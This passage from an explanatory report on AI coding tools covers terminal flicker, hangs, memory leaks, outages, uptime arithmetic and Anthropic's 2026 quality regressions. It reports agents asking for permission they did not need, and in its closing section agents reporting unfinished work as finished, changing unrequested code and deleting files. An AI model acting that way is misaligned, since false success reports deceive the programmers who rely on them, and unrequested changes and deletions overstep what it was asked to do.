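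Clifford's view lies between the two camps. He thinks Anthropic needed a renderer like Lloyd's to do what it wanted, but he doubts that the goal was right. Claude Code treated the whole conversation as a live display, whereas terminal users expect text that has scrolled away to stay unchanged. When the tool compacted a long conversation, it often erased the entire scrollback, including the output of commands the user had run before starting Claude Code. This is worse than a flash because the user may have needed the lost text.

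He prefers the design of Codex, which separates finished parts of the conversation from the part still in progress, so it can leave the finished text alone and redraw only the few lines at the bottom. This seems to be the best argument against Anthropic's original approach, since it keeps the terminal's own scrolling without the full redraws. The drawbacks are modest. Old text cannot change, so a timer that has left the window would stay at its last value, and long lines may wrap badly when the user resizes the window. React probably made the repair harder, but most of the flicker seems to have come from the decision to keep old text changeable even after it had left the window, where the tool could not change it.

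### Two remedies and their costs

Coding tools mostly address these faults by either redrawing only the changes on the ordinary screen or taking over the whole window. The table compares Claude Code's versions of the two remedies.

| | Redrawing only changes | Taking over the window |
|---|---|---|
| Search | The terminal's search covers the conversation | The terminal's search misses it, so the user opens the tool's own search |
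| Selecting text | Drag with the mouse as usual | The tool handles the mouse, and the user holds a key such as Shift for the terminal's own selection |
| Copying | The terminal's usual shortcut | Automatic when the user releases the mouse button, but some terminals block it over remote connections |
| Scrolling | The terminal's own, until a full redraw clears the scrollback | The tool's own, by mouse wheel or keyboard |
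| Remaining faults | Flashes and jumps when text above the window changes | Leftover text in some terminals |

In fullscreen, Claude Code sends only the characters that have changed. Some terminals, most often on Windows, combine these updates incorrectly and leave pieces of old text on the screen. For these users, Anthropic offers a setting that repaints every character in every frame. This brings back full redraws, but of one window of text instead of the whole conversation.

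Anthropic has tried to reduce the other drawbacks. A user can press two keys to write the full conversation into the terminal's scrollback, where ordinary search and selection work again, or can turn off the tool's control of the mouse. These workarounds are reasonable for people who read the manual, but others will press Cmd+F, find nothing, and perhaps conclude that the text is gone.

steipete argued in December 2025 that a coding tool should leave search, selection and scrolling to the terminal. He found that most new tools had gone the other way, often after fighting flicker. Amp, for example, started with Ink and flickered like Claude Code, then moved to the alternate screen in September 2025 with a renderer of its own. Its users could search only for text that was already on the screen. OpenCode also took over the window. Its search did not work as he expected, right-clicking did not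 paste, and the tool failed in the standard macOS terminal on older systems.

Google announced an alternate-screen interface for Gemini CLI on its blog. According to Steinberger, whose account of the episode is the only one, Google withdrew the change less than a week later because users hated it. They had to press Ctrl+S before they could select text to copy. Anthropic's users lost much the same conveniences in April 2026, but they had asked for the new display and could switch back. That may explain why Anthropic's version survived, though it is hard to be sure because the two products also differed in detail.

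Sources disagree about whether Codex uses the alternate screen. Lloyd named it as a tool that avoids flicker by doing so. Steinberger and Clifford both describe it as keeping the conversation in the ordinary scrollback, and Steinberger adds that OpenAI was working on an alternate-screen version, which he hoped it would drop. Lloyd may have had that version in mind. Codex had faults too, and sometimes overwrote lines of text, but the difference was large enough to decide the choice for one programmer in the January discussion, who compared the two tools and said "this problem alone made me pick Codex."

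A small free tool called pi suggests that the ordinary screen can work well. It redraws only what has changed and uses synchronized output. In *What I learned building an opinionated and minimal coding agent*, its developer, Zechner (2025), claims only "(almost) flicker-free updates".

### Cursor's command-line tool in 2026

The most detailed report of a display fault from 2026 concerns Cursor. A customer ran the company's command-line tool on a remote server, and the screen repeatedly froze and then jumped until the customer could not see the input box. In *cursor-agent TUI*, aidando-together (2026) recorded the tool's output. The tool erased and rewrote about 11 lines to advance a small animated symbol by one step.

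The recording contains 2,772 commands to move the cursor up, which at 11 per redraw makes 252 redraws. It is about 240,000 characters long, so the tool sent up to 950 characters to change a single one. The tool never cleared the whole screen, so this fault is unrelated to the scrollback. It also did not use synchronized output. On a local machine the 11 lines arrive almost at once and nobody notices, but a slow connection can split them, and the user then sees half an update followed by a jump.

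Although an AI wrote the customer's report, which the customer then reviewed, Cursor's staff reproduced the fault and confirmed that the customer's setup did not cause it. They later said that a fix was in progress but gave no date. In the meantime, they could only suggest using a different connection program, which reduced the jumps but did not work with every server, or taking snapshots of the screen instead of watching it live. In September, another user described similar trouble on a local machine during heavy tasks, but the staff thought this was a separate fault.

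In August, Pear2565 (2026) reported in *Cursor CLI stuck in endless scrolling bug* that when a long session was reopened, the tool scrolled through it for as long as 15 minutes. The customer said Claude Code and Codex had already fixed the same problem, and was angry that Cursor had closed an earlier report. Cursor's staff replied that the earlier report probably described a different fault. They also mentioned a fault they were already investigating, in which the view jumps about once a second while a reply arrives.

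The coding tool is not always at fault. *M5 MacBook Pro*, a post by carlitochill on Google's forum, describes black screens and missing characters in Antigravity, Google's code editor, often while Claude Code was running in its terminal panel. The black areas also covered other parts of the editor, and the terminal was affected least. This points to the editor or the computer's graphics, but someone who saw only the garbled terminal could easily have reported the problem to Anthropic.

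## Freezes, memory growth and outages

A tool that stops responding gives the user less information about what is wrong than one that flickers. The screen can look much the same whether the model is still reasoning, the program on the user's computer has stalled, a command will never finish, or the vendor's servers are failing. Long reasoning is normal, and the user only has to wait. In the other cases, waiting may not help, and the remedy depends on the cause.

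### Telling the causes apart

The interface runs on the user's own computer, so it can display typed text without the vendor's servers. If typing still works during a delay, the local program is running, and the delay probably comes from the model, a command or the network.

| Cause | What the user sees | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The model is still reasoning | Typing works, and a timer or spinner keeps moving | Wait, and look for a progress message |
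| The local program has stalled | Typed letters appear late or not at all | Look in the computer's list of running programs for heavy processor or memory use by the tool or the terminal |
| A command never returns | Typing works, and the tool shows the command as running | If it is safe to repeat, run it in a second window, where it may turn out to be waiting for an answer |
| The vendor's servers are failing | Typing works, but errors or retry messages appear | Send a short request from a new session, then look at the status page |

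Claude Code's delays and errors became easier to interpret in April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026), a failed connection now produces a retry message immediately instead of a silent spinner, and error messages distinguish server limits from plan limits. Version 2.1.116 added progress hints such as "almost done thinking", according to its release notes. Anthropic had earlier reduced the tool's reasoning setting because long pauses looked like freezes.

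The signs can still be misleading. In one rare Claude Code fault, the screen stopped updating while the program kept running, which would look like a local stall. Status pages can also lag behind outages. On 24 August, logins to Claude Code failed from 20:00 to 20:08 UTC, and Anthropic (2026) posted its first notice at 20:11. Ten days earlier, a certificate problem had kept people from reaching the status page for about three hours.

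### Pauses to reclaim memory

Claude Code's interface runs on JavaScript, a language in which programs create objects, such as a box on the screen, without having to delete them. The runtime, the software that executes the program, periodically frees the memory of objects that are no longer used. The program has to stop during part of this process, called garbage collection, but the pause is usually too short to notice.

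In the January discussion that behnamoh started, Lloyd explained why the pauses became noticeable. Each new frame creates objects, and the more objects there are, the more often the runtime has to stop to clean them up. On slower machines the pauses lasted seconds. At 60 frames a second, a two-second pause means 120 missed frames, and letters typed during the pause appear only after it ends. Lloyd said this had surprised him too.

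Lloyd traced the pauses to two features of the new renderer. It rebuilt larger parts of the interface more often than the old one did, which the team largely fixed by reusing results that had not changed. It also kept two copies of the screen's grid of characters. A window of 200 columns and 50 lines has 10,000 positions, so if a program stores each position as a separate object, the runtime has to examine 20,000 objects for the two copies. Lloyd moved the grid into packed arrays, which hold plain numbers in one block and leave the runtime far less to examine.

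One user in the same discussion reported waiting 40 seconds or more for typed letters to appear while Claude Code repeatedly ran a test suite on a laptop using battery power. Garbage collection is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the tests competed for a processor that the laptop had already slowed down to stay cool. The complaint came two days after Anthropic released the repaired renderer to everyone, which suggests that the repair didn't cover every case.

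### Memory that keeps growing

A program has a memory leak when it fails to release memory it no longer needs. Leaks are easy to miss in a short test but can fill a computer's memory over days, and coding tools often run that long.

Claude Code drew widespread attention to a memory leak in Ghostty, a terminal emulator. Users reported extreme memory use, in one case 37 GB after ten days. Hashimoto (2026) explains the cause in *Finding and Fixing Ghostty's Largest Memory Leak*. Ghostty stores text in blocks of memory, most of which have a standard size and go back into a pool for reuse. Lines with many emoji, styles or links need a larger block, which Ghostty requests from the operating system and must later return.

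When the scrollback reaches its limit, Ghostty saves time by clearing the oldest block and reusing it as the newest. When it did this with large blocks, it relabeled them as standard ones without shrinking them. Because of the label, it treated these blocks as part of the pool when it later discarded them, and never returned their memory.

The bug dated back to at least version 1.0, but large blocks were rare before Claude Code. Claude Code produced a lot of scrollback and printed many characters made up of several codes, which need large blocks. Hashimoto says the bug "is not Claude Code's fault", and he seems right, since a terminal should handle any valid text. But Claude Code's full redraws probably made the leak worse, because each one could send a long conversation through the scrollback again.

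Hashimoto's project had automatic leak tests, but they never reproduced these conditions. He announced the fix on 10 January and planned to include it in the regular release in March. On 21 January Lloyd recommended Ghostty to Claude Code users because it did not flicker, and another commenter warned them about the leak. A subscriber who took Lloyd's advice and installed the regular version could have avoided the flicker but encountered the leak.

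Software can use a lot of memory without leaking it. Neowin's *Claude on Windows is eating up massive amounts of RAM* describes a complaint about Claude's desktop app for Windows, first filed in February and still open in June. Once someone had used the app's agent mode or Cowork, Anthropic's tool for office tasks, the app started a virtual machine (a simulated computer) at every launch, even for a plain chat. The virtual machine took up about 1.8 GB of memory, nearly a quarter of the total on an 8 GB laptop, while using no processor time. The problem did not affect the command-line tool.

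Commands and code written by Claude run inside the virtual machine, isolated from the user's system, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*. Limiting the damage from a bad command may well justify using 1.8 GB of memory, but someone who only wants to chat runs no commands and doesn't benefit from this protection.

Claude Code itself has had memory leaks. Anthropic's February notes for version 2.1.49 list a fix for a code-analysis component that caused unlimited memory growth in long sessions. In April the company fixed a leak that kept dozens of old copies of the conversation's message list in memory. In both cases memory grew during long sessions, so users could limit the growth by restarting the tool, provided they could get their session back.

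### Hangs, crashes and failed resumes

Anthropic's release notes show that they sometimes could not. The table gives examples of faults the company fixed in April, on 18 September and in early December 2026. The September entries come from Anthropic's *Claude Code changelog*, and the December ones from a copy of that changelog in Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

| Fixed in | Hang | Crash | Failed resume |
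|---|---|---|---|
| April | Calls to add-on tools never ended if the connection dropped during the reply | A permission request from one of a team of agents | Large sessions came back without the conversation's context |
| September | Automated sessions gave no result after an internal error | Start-up with a damaged theme setting | The tool crashed if a saved message had an unexpected form |
| December | The first request waited up to ten minutes for a slow Git status check | Many long results collapsing at once in fullscreen mode | The tool could not find sessions by name if the name held invisible characters, as some Persian and Hindi words do |

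The entries rarely include the number of people a fault affected. One exception is a December fix for the VS Code panel, which had frozen for about five seconds on each large edit "in most chats". The same release also fixed a fault on Linux that made memory use grow by gigabytes while a build created and removed many files, as builds routinely do.

Many of the hangs occurred because Claude Code waited far too long for another program or server to respond. When a request to count tokens got no reply, reading a large file could hang for ten minutes or more. In cloud sessions, a command that expected keyboard input hung for ten minutes. The usual fix is a time limit. Claude Code now stops waiting for the Git check after 30 seconds and, by default, for an unresponsive language server (a helper program that analyzes code) after 60 seconds. Engineers have put time limits on such calls for decades,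 so it is hard to excuse these faults on the grounds that the technology is new.

Choosing a time limit is harder when the tool is waiting for a language model, because a silent server may be broken or still reasoning. On 10 April Anthropic corrected a five-minute limit on requests, which had cut off extended reasoning. Three days later it made the tool abandon replies that delivered no data for five minutes. The new rule measures silence instead of total time, which seems the better test. On 15 April the company also capped certain retries that had caused hangs of several minutes when its servers were unreachable. It removed the cap the next day, saying the cap "traded long waits for more outright failures".

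A fix can also create a new defect. The 13 April release stopped sessions from hanging when an add-on server sent malformed output. It closed the connection instead, but this also disconnected servers that had printed only one stray line. Anthropic corrected this two days later. A customer with automatic updates could therefore have experienced both defects and the final fix within three days.

### Uptime in hours

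Vendors describe the reliability of their servers as a percentage of time. To convert it into hours:

hours of downtime = (1 − uptime) × days × 24

An uptime of 99.5% over 30 days means 0.005 × 30 × 24 = 3.6 hours of downtime. The next table shows the results of the same formula for figures from the status pages of Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI (2026), with OpenAI's period taken as 90 days.

| Service | Period | Uptime | Hours of downtime |
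|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 90 days to 10 June 2026 | 99.02% | 21.2 |
| Claude Code | 90 days to 26 August 2026 | 99.38% | 13.4 |
| claude.ai | 90 days to 26 August 2026 | 99.36% | 13.8 |
| Codex | December 2025 to March 2026 | 100% | 0 |
| ChatGPT | December 2025 to March 2026 | 99.91% | 1.9 |

OpenAI's *Elevated Codex Error Rate* (2026) records about two hours of trouble with Codex on 27 January, classed as "degraded performance". GitHub's method for calculating its uptime percentage, which it describes as based on industry standards, counts a major outage in full, a partial outage at 30%, and degraded performance not at all. An hour of partial outage becomes 18 minutes of downtime. OpenAI appears to exclude degraded performance too. If Anthropic uses GitHub's weights, its 13.4 hours of downtime could stand for as many as 45 hours of partial outage. Any compensation that a contract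 promises for downtime will also depend on how downtime is defined.

An average over day and night also understates the loss to people who work during business hours. Between 12 and 24 August, Anthropic posted 13 incidents affecting its models, logins or Claude Code. Ten began between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m. New York time, perhaps because demand is highest then.

OpenAI's services were less reliable in the summer than the winter figures would suggest. On 25 July, Codex, ChatGPT and OpenAI's API all had errors at the same time. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026) reports that this was the fourth incident in four days. On 7 October, people could not start new threads in the latest version of OpenAI's desktop app for almost ten hours. Pingoru's *OpenAI API Outage History* (2026), a third-party copy of OpenAI's notices, lists Codex as the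 affected component and rates the incident as minor.

Copilot's record depends on which failures GitHub counts as Copilot's. On 13 January, a configuration error in a model update caused a 46-minute outage, with an error rate that averaged 18% and peaked at 100% (GitHub, 2026). Recovery took another 35 minutes because OpenAI, a model supplier, was also having problems. GitHub has since begun listing model suppliers' failures separately, reasoning that customers can switch to another model.

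GitHub's *Incident with Copilot AI Model Providers* (2026) reports that on 29 July, requests to Anthropic's Fable 5 model failed more often than usual for about two hours, with a peak failure rate of 21%. The average failure rate across all Copilot requests was 0.006%. That average is accurate but means little to a customer who chose Copilot for that model. Copilot also depends on the rest of GitHub, and ITPro's *The GitHub outage explained* lists it among the services disrupted by an eight-hour outage in August.

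Cursor (2026) listed incidents on its status page in October but gave no uptime percentage. On 13 October, a widespread failure affected its editor, cloud agents and other services for almost three hours. Cursor also reported separate problems with Anthropic's models and with Grok that month. Pulsetic (2026), a monitoring service, counted 81 Cursor incidents in the 90 days to 19 November, 19 of them major or critical. Half were over in about an hour.

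Outside counts can make any vendor look much worse than its official percentage. Pingoru's *Anthropic Outage History* (2026) found that Anthropic had an incident open for 371 of June's 720 hours. The total for June, July and August was 546 hours, about 40 times the downtime that Anthropic gave for Claude Code over nearly the same period. The gap is wide because Pingoru includes every product and every severity, and a small problem can stay open for days. Pingoru found 413 hours for OpenAI in June by the same measure. Neither approach gives subscribers the figure they need, the share of their own requests that failed.

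### When the usage meter is wrong

A service can also reject requests while its servers are healthy. On 18 June 2026, a faulty usage meter showed about 3% of Claude Pro and Max subscribers the wrong limit and blocked some of them. On 7 October, Anthropic wrongly paused some organizations for reaching their spending limits and rejected their requests, including those from Claude Code, according to Pingoru's copy of the company's notice.

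The checks described earlier don't catch these faults. Typing works and the status page may be green, but the tool gives a clear but false reason for stopping. A subscriber has little chance of proving this, because the vendor normally holds the only record of usage. Some people will wait for the limit to reset or buy a larger plan. When a meter stops subscribers early, they get less than they bought, even if the uptime percentage doesn't reflect the loss.

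## Updates that made the tools worse

An update can also make a tool worse, so that subscribers get less than they paid for even when the servers are up and the usage meter is accurate. Often the subscriber has installed nothing, because the quality of an answer depends on the model, the maker's instructions to it, the default settings and the servers that run it, and the maker can change all of these remotely.

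Claude Code downloads new versions in the background and switches to them at the next launch, according to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*. A new version typically changes the system prompt (the standing instructions that Claude Code sends to the model with every request) or the tool descriptions. Users can turn off automatic updates, but Anthropic can still change the servers, so a programmer who keeps the same version for a month may still find that its answers get worse.

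### Three changes in seven weeks

On 23 April 2026, after weeks of complaints, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a decline in Claude Code's quality to three separate changes. The changes also affected Cowork and the company's kit for building agents, but not developers who called the models directly.

| Change | Began | Ended | Days | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
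| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April | 34 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Repeated deletion of old reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | 15 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Instruction to write less | 16 April | 20 April | 4 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Reasoning effort controls how long the model works on a problem before it answers. More effort generally improves the result but uses more of the subscriber's allowance. Anthropic set the default to high when it released Opus 4.6 in February, and some users then waited so long for answers that the program seemed frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort was much faster and only slightly worse on most tasks. Anthropic made medium the default and explained the change in a dialog box.

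Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic added a notice at startup and a visible effort selector, but most people stayed on medium effort, perhaps because they were content with it or had never looked at the setting. On 7 April Anthropic restored high effort and called the change "the wrong tradeoff".

Anthropic also instructed Opus 4.7 to write less, because the model tended to be wordy, which helped it with hard problems but used more tokens. The instruction was to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and final answers to 100 words, unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of internal testing showed no harm. Engineers ran a broader set of tests only after the release, removing lines of the system prompt to measure each one's effect. One of these tests showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

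A drop of that size is easy to miss. If a tool's success rate falls from 80% to 77%, a tester needs about 2,900 tasks with each version to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the drop. The 3% figure comes from a single test, so the effect on ordinary work could have been larger or smaller.

One Reddit user said the length instructions were still in the system prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* treats this as confirmed, but the user objected to the phrase "short and concise", which does not appear in the withdrawn text. The user may have found a different instruction with a similar effect.

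### How lost reasoning used up allowances

The 26 March change did the most complicated damage. With every request, Claude Code sends the model the whole conversation, including the model's own earlier reasoning. Anthropic's servers cache text they have recently processed so they don't have to process it again. A new request can use the cache only up to the first point where it differs from an earlier request. The servers have to process everything after that point, which engineers call a cache miss.

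The cache also expires when a session has been idle for long enough. InfoQ reports an extreme example from Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code. If someone left a 900,000-token conversation for an hour, their next message would miss the cache entirely and use up a significant part of their limit. Anthropic wanted to reduce this usage. Since the servers had to process the conversation again anyway, the tool would first shorten it by clearing old reasoning once. A bug made the tool clear old reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session.

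In the web shop example, suppose the model finds that the test is right and corrects the discount function. The programmer returns from a long lunch and asks for several related changes. The model still has a record of the edit but soon loses the reasoning behind it. It may then investigate the same question again or even reverse the edit. Users reported this kind of forgetfulness and repetition, along with odd choices of tools.

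The repeated deletions also caused cache misses. With each request, the tool kept only the newest block of reasoning. By the next request that block was no longer the newest, so the tool deleted it, and the conversation stopped matching the cached copy. A single deletion would have caused one miss, but the bug could cause one with every request.

Cache misses are expensive because processing new text costs far more than reading it from the cache. The table shows what developers pay per million tokens. The Fable price comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which describes the model released in November 2026. The other prices come from Anthropic's *Pricing*.

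| Model | Uncached input | Cached input | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | $8 | $0.20 | 40 |
| Opus 5.5 | $4 | $0.20 | 20 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $0.20 | 10 |
| Haiku 4.5 | $1 | $0.10 | 10 |

For the models that the bug affected, reading text at full price costs 10 times as much as reading it from the cache. Suppose the programmer's conversation is 200,000 tokens long and the tool makes 30 requests after lunch. If one full-price reading of the conversation counts as 1, a cached reading counts as 0.1. The first request misses the cache in either case.

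Working as designed: 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9

With the bug: 30 × 1 = 30

The bug makes the afternoon's input about 7.7 times as expensive. Subscribers don't pay by the token, but if their allowance runs down in proportion to these prices, work that should have used 5% of it would have used nearly 40%. At today's prices for Opus 5.5, the same bug would make the input about 12 times as expensive, raising the cost from $1.96 to $24, because cached input has become cheaper relative to uncached input.

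This is close to the worst case, because it assumes that every request missed the cache completely. Text before the first deletion could still match. If half of the conversation had come from the cache each time, the total would have been about 17, or 4.3 times the normal cost. On the other hand, developers pay 1.25 to 2 times the input price to store text in the cache, and the bug would have made the tool store the same conversation repeatedly. Anthropic has not published how much of each request missed. It says only that it believes the misses caused the reports of limits draining too fast.

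They probably weren't the only cause. Anthropic had also shortened the life of Claude Code's cache from one hour to five minutes for many requests. Singh, in *The five minute window*, dates this change to about 7 March, based on a bug report by a user named Sean Swanson. The deletion bug cannot explain complaints about limits from before 26 March, but the cache change could.

Anthropic maintained that the shorter cache should not raise costs, while some Pro users reported getting as few as two prompts in five hours, according to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Adjusts Claude Code Cache Settings Amid User Quota Issues*. They could both be right, because the shorter cache saves money when requests come in quick succession but can cost more when users pause between them. Storing text costs 1.25 times the input price for five minutes and twice the input price for an hour, and reading it back costs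 0.1 times the input price. Two requests in quick succession therefore cost 1.35 times the input price with the short cache and 2.1 times with the long one. If the user waits ten minutes between requests, the short cache expires and the text has to be stored again, which raises the total to 2.5 times the input price, while the long cache still costs 2.1 times.

Subscribers now get the one-hour cache for their main conversation, as long as they stay within their plan's included usage. Claude Code may also compact a long, idle conversation, which deals with the problem the March change was meant to solve. Users can turn this off.

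### What users had reported

The best-known complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD, who wrote on GitHub that Claude "cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering". She audited 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls. According to *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026), she found that between late February and early March Claude went from reading several files before making a change to editing almost at once. It also stopped too early more often and asked for permission it didn't need.

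Cherny, writing as bcherny on Hacker News, thanked Laurenzo for the analysis but disputed part of it. He said that since February, Claude Code had hidden the model's reasoning from users by default, so the saved session files no longer contained it. Someone auditing those files could mistake hidden reasoning for missing reasoning. This is a good objection to Laurenzo's estimate of how deeply the model reasoned, but not to her count of how often it read files before editing them, because the session files still recorded those actions.

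The decline she measured began in late February, before the earliest of the three changes in Anthropic's report, which dates from 4 March. Cherny mentioned another change, made on 9 February, that let the model decide how long to reason. Anthropic did not discuss it in its report, and it may account for some of the early complaints. But in the same discussion, a user called noxa, who claimed to have written the audit, said that the problems continued even with this feature off and effort set to the maximum.

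A complaint by Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, fits the report better. Nolan quotes him on 14 April as saying that Claude Code had been "extremely sloppy" for two weeks, even though he had set effort to the maximum. The lower default can't explain the sloppiness, but the deletion bug could if he often returned to old sessions.

Other numbers from the period are weak evidence. Dave Kennedy, who heads the security company TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. His measure combined defects, security problems and completed tasks, so it is not comparable with Anthropic's 3%. The security company Veracode found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of its test tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1. Both results are poor, but they are not evidence that the spring updates made the tools worse.

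### Why Anthropic's checks missed the bug

The code that deleted the reasoning passed reviews by several people and by automated tools. It also passed tests of its individual parts and of the whole program, and Anthropic's staff used it in their work. According to Anthropic, the fault went unnoticed mainly because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. A test that runs a few requests and ends never leaves a session idle that long.

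Two unrelated experiments made the bug even harder to find. One changed how messages queued on the servers for staff only. The other changed how the tool displayed reasoning and unintentionally suppressed the bug in most terminal sessions, so engineers couldn't reproduce it even with the public version. This suggests that many terminal users never had the bug either, though Anthropic has not said how many people did. Once engineers started looking for the cause, they took more than a week to find and confirm it.

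Some customers routinely return to idle sessions, though Anthropic calls this a "corner case", meaning an unusual combination of conditions. Willison (2026) counted 11 Claude Code sessions that he had left open, and estimated that he spent more time in such sessions than in new ones. Anthropic could have measured how often customers return to idle sessions before it decided how thoroughly to test them.

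Later the company ran its automated code reviewer on the faulty change again. With access to all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging for future reviews, but finding a bug is easier in a change known to contain one. A fair test would also count false alarms on sound code.

Anthropic says the wider delay arose because each change affected different users at different times. Together the changes looked like a vague decline, which is hard to tell apart from the complaints that any popular product receives. Anthropic began investigating reports in early March, but at first it could not reproduce the problems in its tests or in its staff's own use. This explanation is plausible for the deletion bug and the length instruction. It is weaker for the lower effort setting, since Anthropic knew what it had changed and had predicted a small loss of quality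 from its own tests.

### The response and its critics

In early April, Cherny was still defending medium effort as a "sweet spot" for most users. Anthropic reversed the change soon afterwards, but the news did not spread widely. A week after the reversal, Nolan described a return to high effort as something the company would test, and only for Team and Enterprise customers. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) found that on 16 April people on X, GitHub and Reddit were still exchanging prompts and benchmarks to work out what had changed.

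The report appeared seven weeks after the first change and 13 days after Anthropic had fixed the deletion bug. Kennedy said he was glad to have it, "but a month to get this out is crummy." Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* that several customers said the company had "gaslit" them by implying that nothing was wrong. Anthropic rejected the charge that it had not been open, and pointed out that it had documented the causes in full. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argues that an explanation weeks later is not enough, because developers need a warning during the problem. This seems right, since a programmer who had known in March that old sessions were unreliable could have started new ones.

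On 23 April, Anthropic reset the usage limits of all subscribers. This was simple and immediate, and nobody had to prove a loss. However, a reset helps subscribers most when they have nearly used up their allowance and not at all when they have just received a new one, so its value had little to do with what each person had lost. It also did not help people who had already canceled.

Anthropic also promised to change how it releases updates. More of its staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code, and every change to the system prompt would go through a broad set of tests for each model. Changes that might make the model less capable would reach users gradually, after a waiting period. These measures address the faults described in the report fairly directly, but they don't include notifying subscribers of changes, which one Hacker News commenter had asked for. Anthropic offered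 a new account on X and discussion threads on GitHub for that purpose.

### Earlier faults on the servers

Seven months earlier, Anthropic had published a similar report about a different part of the product. In August and early September 2025, three infrastructure faults intermittently made Claude's answers worse. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, the system sent some requests to the wrong servers, put odd characters or broken code into some answers, and chose lower-quality responses more often than it should have.

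The routing fault affected 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model when it began on 5 August and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August, according to *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), a summary of Anthropic's report. A monthly average would not have shown that peak. A separate fault affected the stronger Opus 4 and 4.1 models for 56.5 hours, according to Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025).

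Customers could do even less about these faults than about the ones in 2026. A Claude Code user can raise the effort setting or start a new session, but can't control which server handles a request. However, Anthropic did warn customers sooner. It opened an incident on its status page while it was still investigating, and its *Model output quality* (2025) shows updates there before the full report came out on 17 September. This is close to what LeadDev asked for in 2026.

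OpenAI investigated complaints about Codex in the same autumn and reached a less definite result. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, found no single large problem that would explain a steady decline. The team instead found several small ones:

- Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, and OpenAI stopped using it.
- Each compaction of a conversation made the model less accurate, and a growing share of sessions used compaction.
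- When an edit failed, the model sometimes deleted the file and created it again, which could go wrong if something interrupted it in between.
- A bug in how the system restricted the model's choice of words made it switch languages in the middle of an answer, in fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

The compaction finding suggests that Codex could seem to get worse even if the software stayed the same, because people held longer conversations with it. OpenAI had encouraged longer conversations by adding compaction, which summarizes earlier messages. It responded by improving the summaries and warning users to keep conversations short.

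The investigation also shows how much a maker can vary a product remotely. OpenAI removed more than 60 feature flags, which turn a change on for some or all users, and was removing 80 more. With so many flags, two customers on the same version may have been using noticeably different products. OpenAI also moved its whole staff to the same setup as its customers, and Anthropic partly did the same six months later.

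Even so, Fitch reports in *Ghost in the Codex Machine* that the investigation missed a fault. A Codex release of 1 October 2025 contained a security measure that altered environment variables, the settings that programs inherit when they start. Commands that Codex ran could behave differently from the same commands typed by the user, and Fitch says they fell back to other methods without an obvious error message. The fault occurred only in public releases and only on some computers. Fitch reported it on 8 January 2026 and a fix followed the next day, 100 days after the release. OpenAI's general conclusion may still be correct, since Fitch's account doesn't establish how many users the fault affected.

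Updates can also introduce errors outside a tool's answers. Orosz (May 2026) noted in *Did capacity shortages turn Anthropic hostile to devs?* that Microsoft's editor VS Code had credited Copilot as a co-author of code that Copilot had not helped write. This made the project's record of authorship wrong, though it did not affect the code itself.

### A fault or a trade-off

The deletion bug was clearly a fault, because the software did something its engineers did not intend. The length instruction is a less clear example, because it shortened the model's answers as Anthropic intended. It can still fairly be called a regression, because Anthropic did not know it would also make the code worse.

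The lower effort setting is hard to call a defect because the software worked as planned. Anthropic weighed quality against speed, tested the result, told users and let them change it back. Many people would have chosen medium effort themselves because it made their allowance last longer. If a company could never adjust such a default, it could not correct a poor one.

But the change affected some users more than others. One user in the Hacker News discussion didn't notice the new default until the quality of the output "nosedived", and estimated that they lost a day's work as a result. Nolan also reports that Pro subscribers who used Cowork or Claude's desktop app couldn't change the effort setting at all. For them, it makes little difference that the tradeoff was deliberate, because they were paying the same price for a tool that now worked at medium effort instead of high.

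Many customers suspected that Anthropic had lowered the default effort to save computing power, which was scarce that spring. The company told Nolan that demand had "stretched" its infrastructure, and a memo from OpenAI's revenue chief claimed that Anthropic had failed to secure enough capacity. Anthropic denies that it ever degrades its models on purpose. That denial could be true even if the customers were right, because the company changed how long the model worked, not the model itself. Anthropic restored high effort while capacity was still tight, which is some evidence against the suspicion, though strong complaints might have forced it to do so. Outsiders can't tell which motive drove the change, because a lower default saved users time and also saved the company money.

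For a buyer, a better test than motive is whether the seller clearly disclosed the change and let existing customers keep what they had. The effort change passes only for people who saw the dialog box and could use the setting. The shorter cache does worse because customers had to discover it from their own usage. Singh says that change is "not a bug", and he is right in engineering terms, but some subscribers still got less work done for the same price.

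Anthropic is more open about one current trade-off. When a safety filter flags a request to Fable 5.2, Claude Code can send it to a less capable model, and the session then continues on that model. The switch also makes the servers reprocess the whole conversation at the uncached rate. Programmers who work on security software may well find this annoying, but they can read about it on the product's page before they subscribe.

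## False reports of success, unrequested changes and deleted data

An AI coding tool can run smoothly and still report unfinished work as finished, change code that nobody asked it to touch, break an explicit instruction or wrongly delete files. These are faults in the behavior of the agent, which is the model and harness acting together. Bug trackers probably miss many of them because programmers often correct a poor answer without reporting it, so logs of their conversations with the agent are better evidence.

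### What developers objected to

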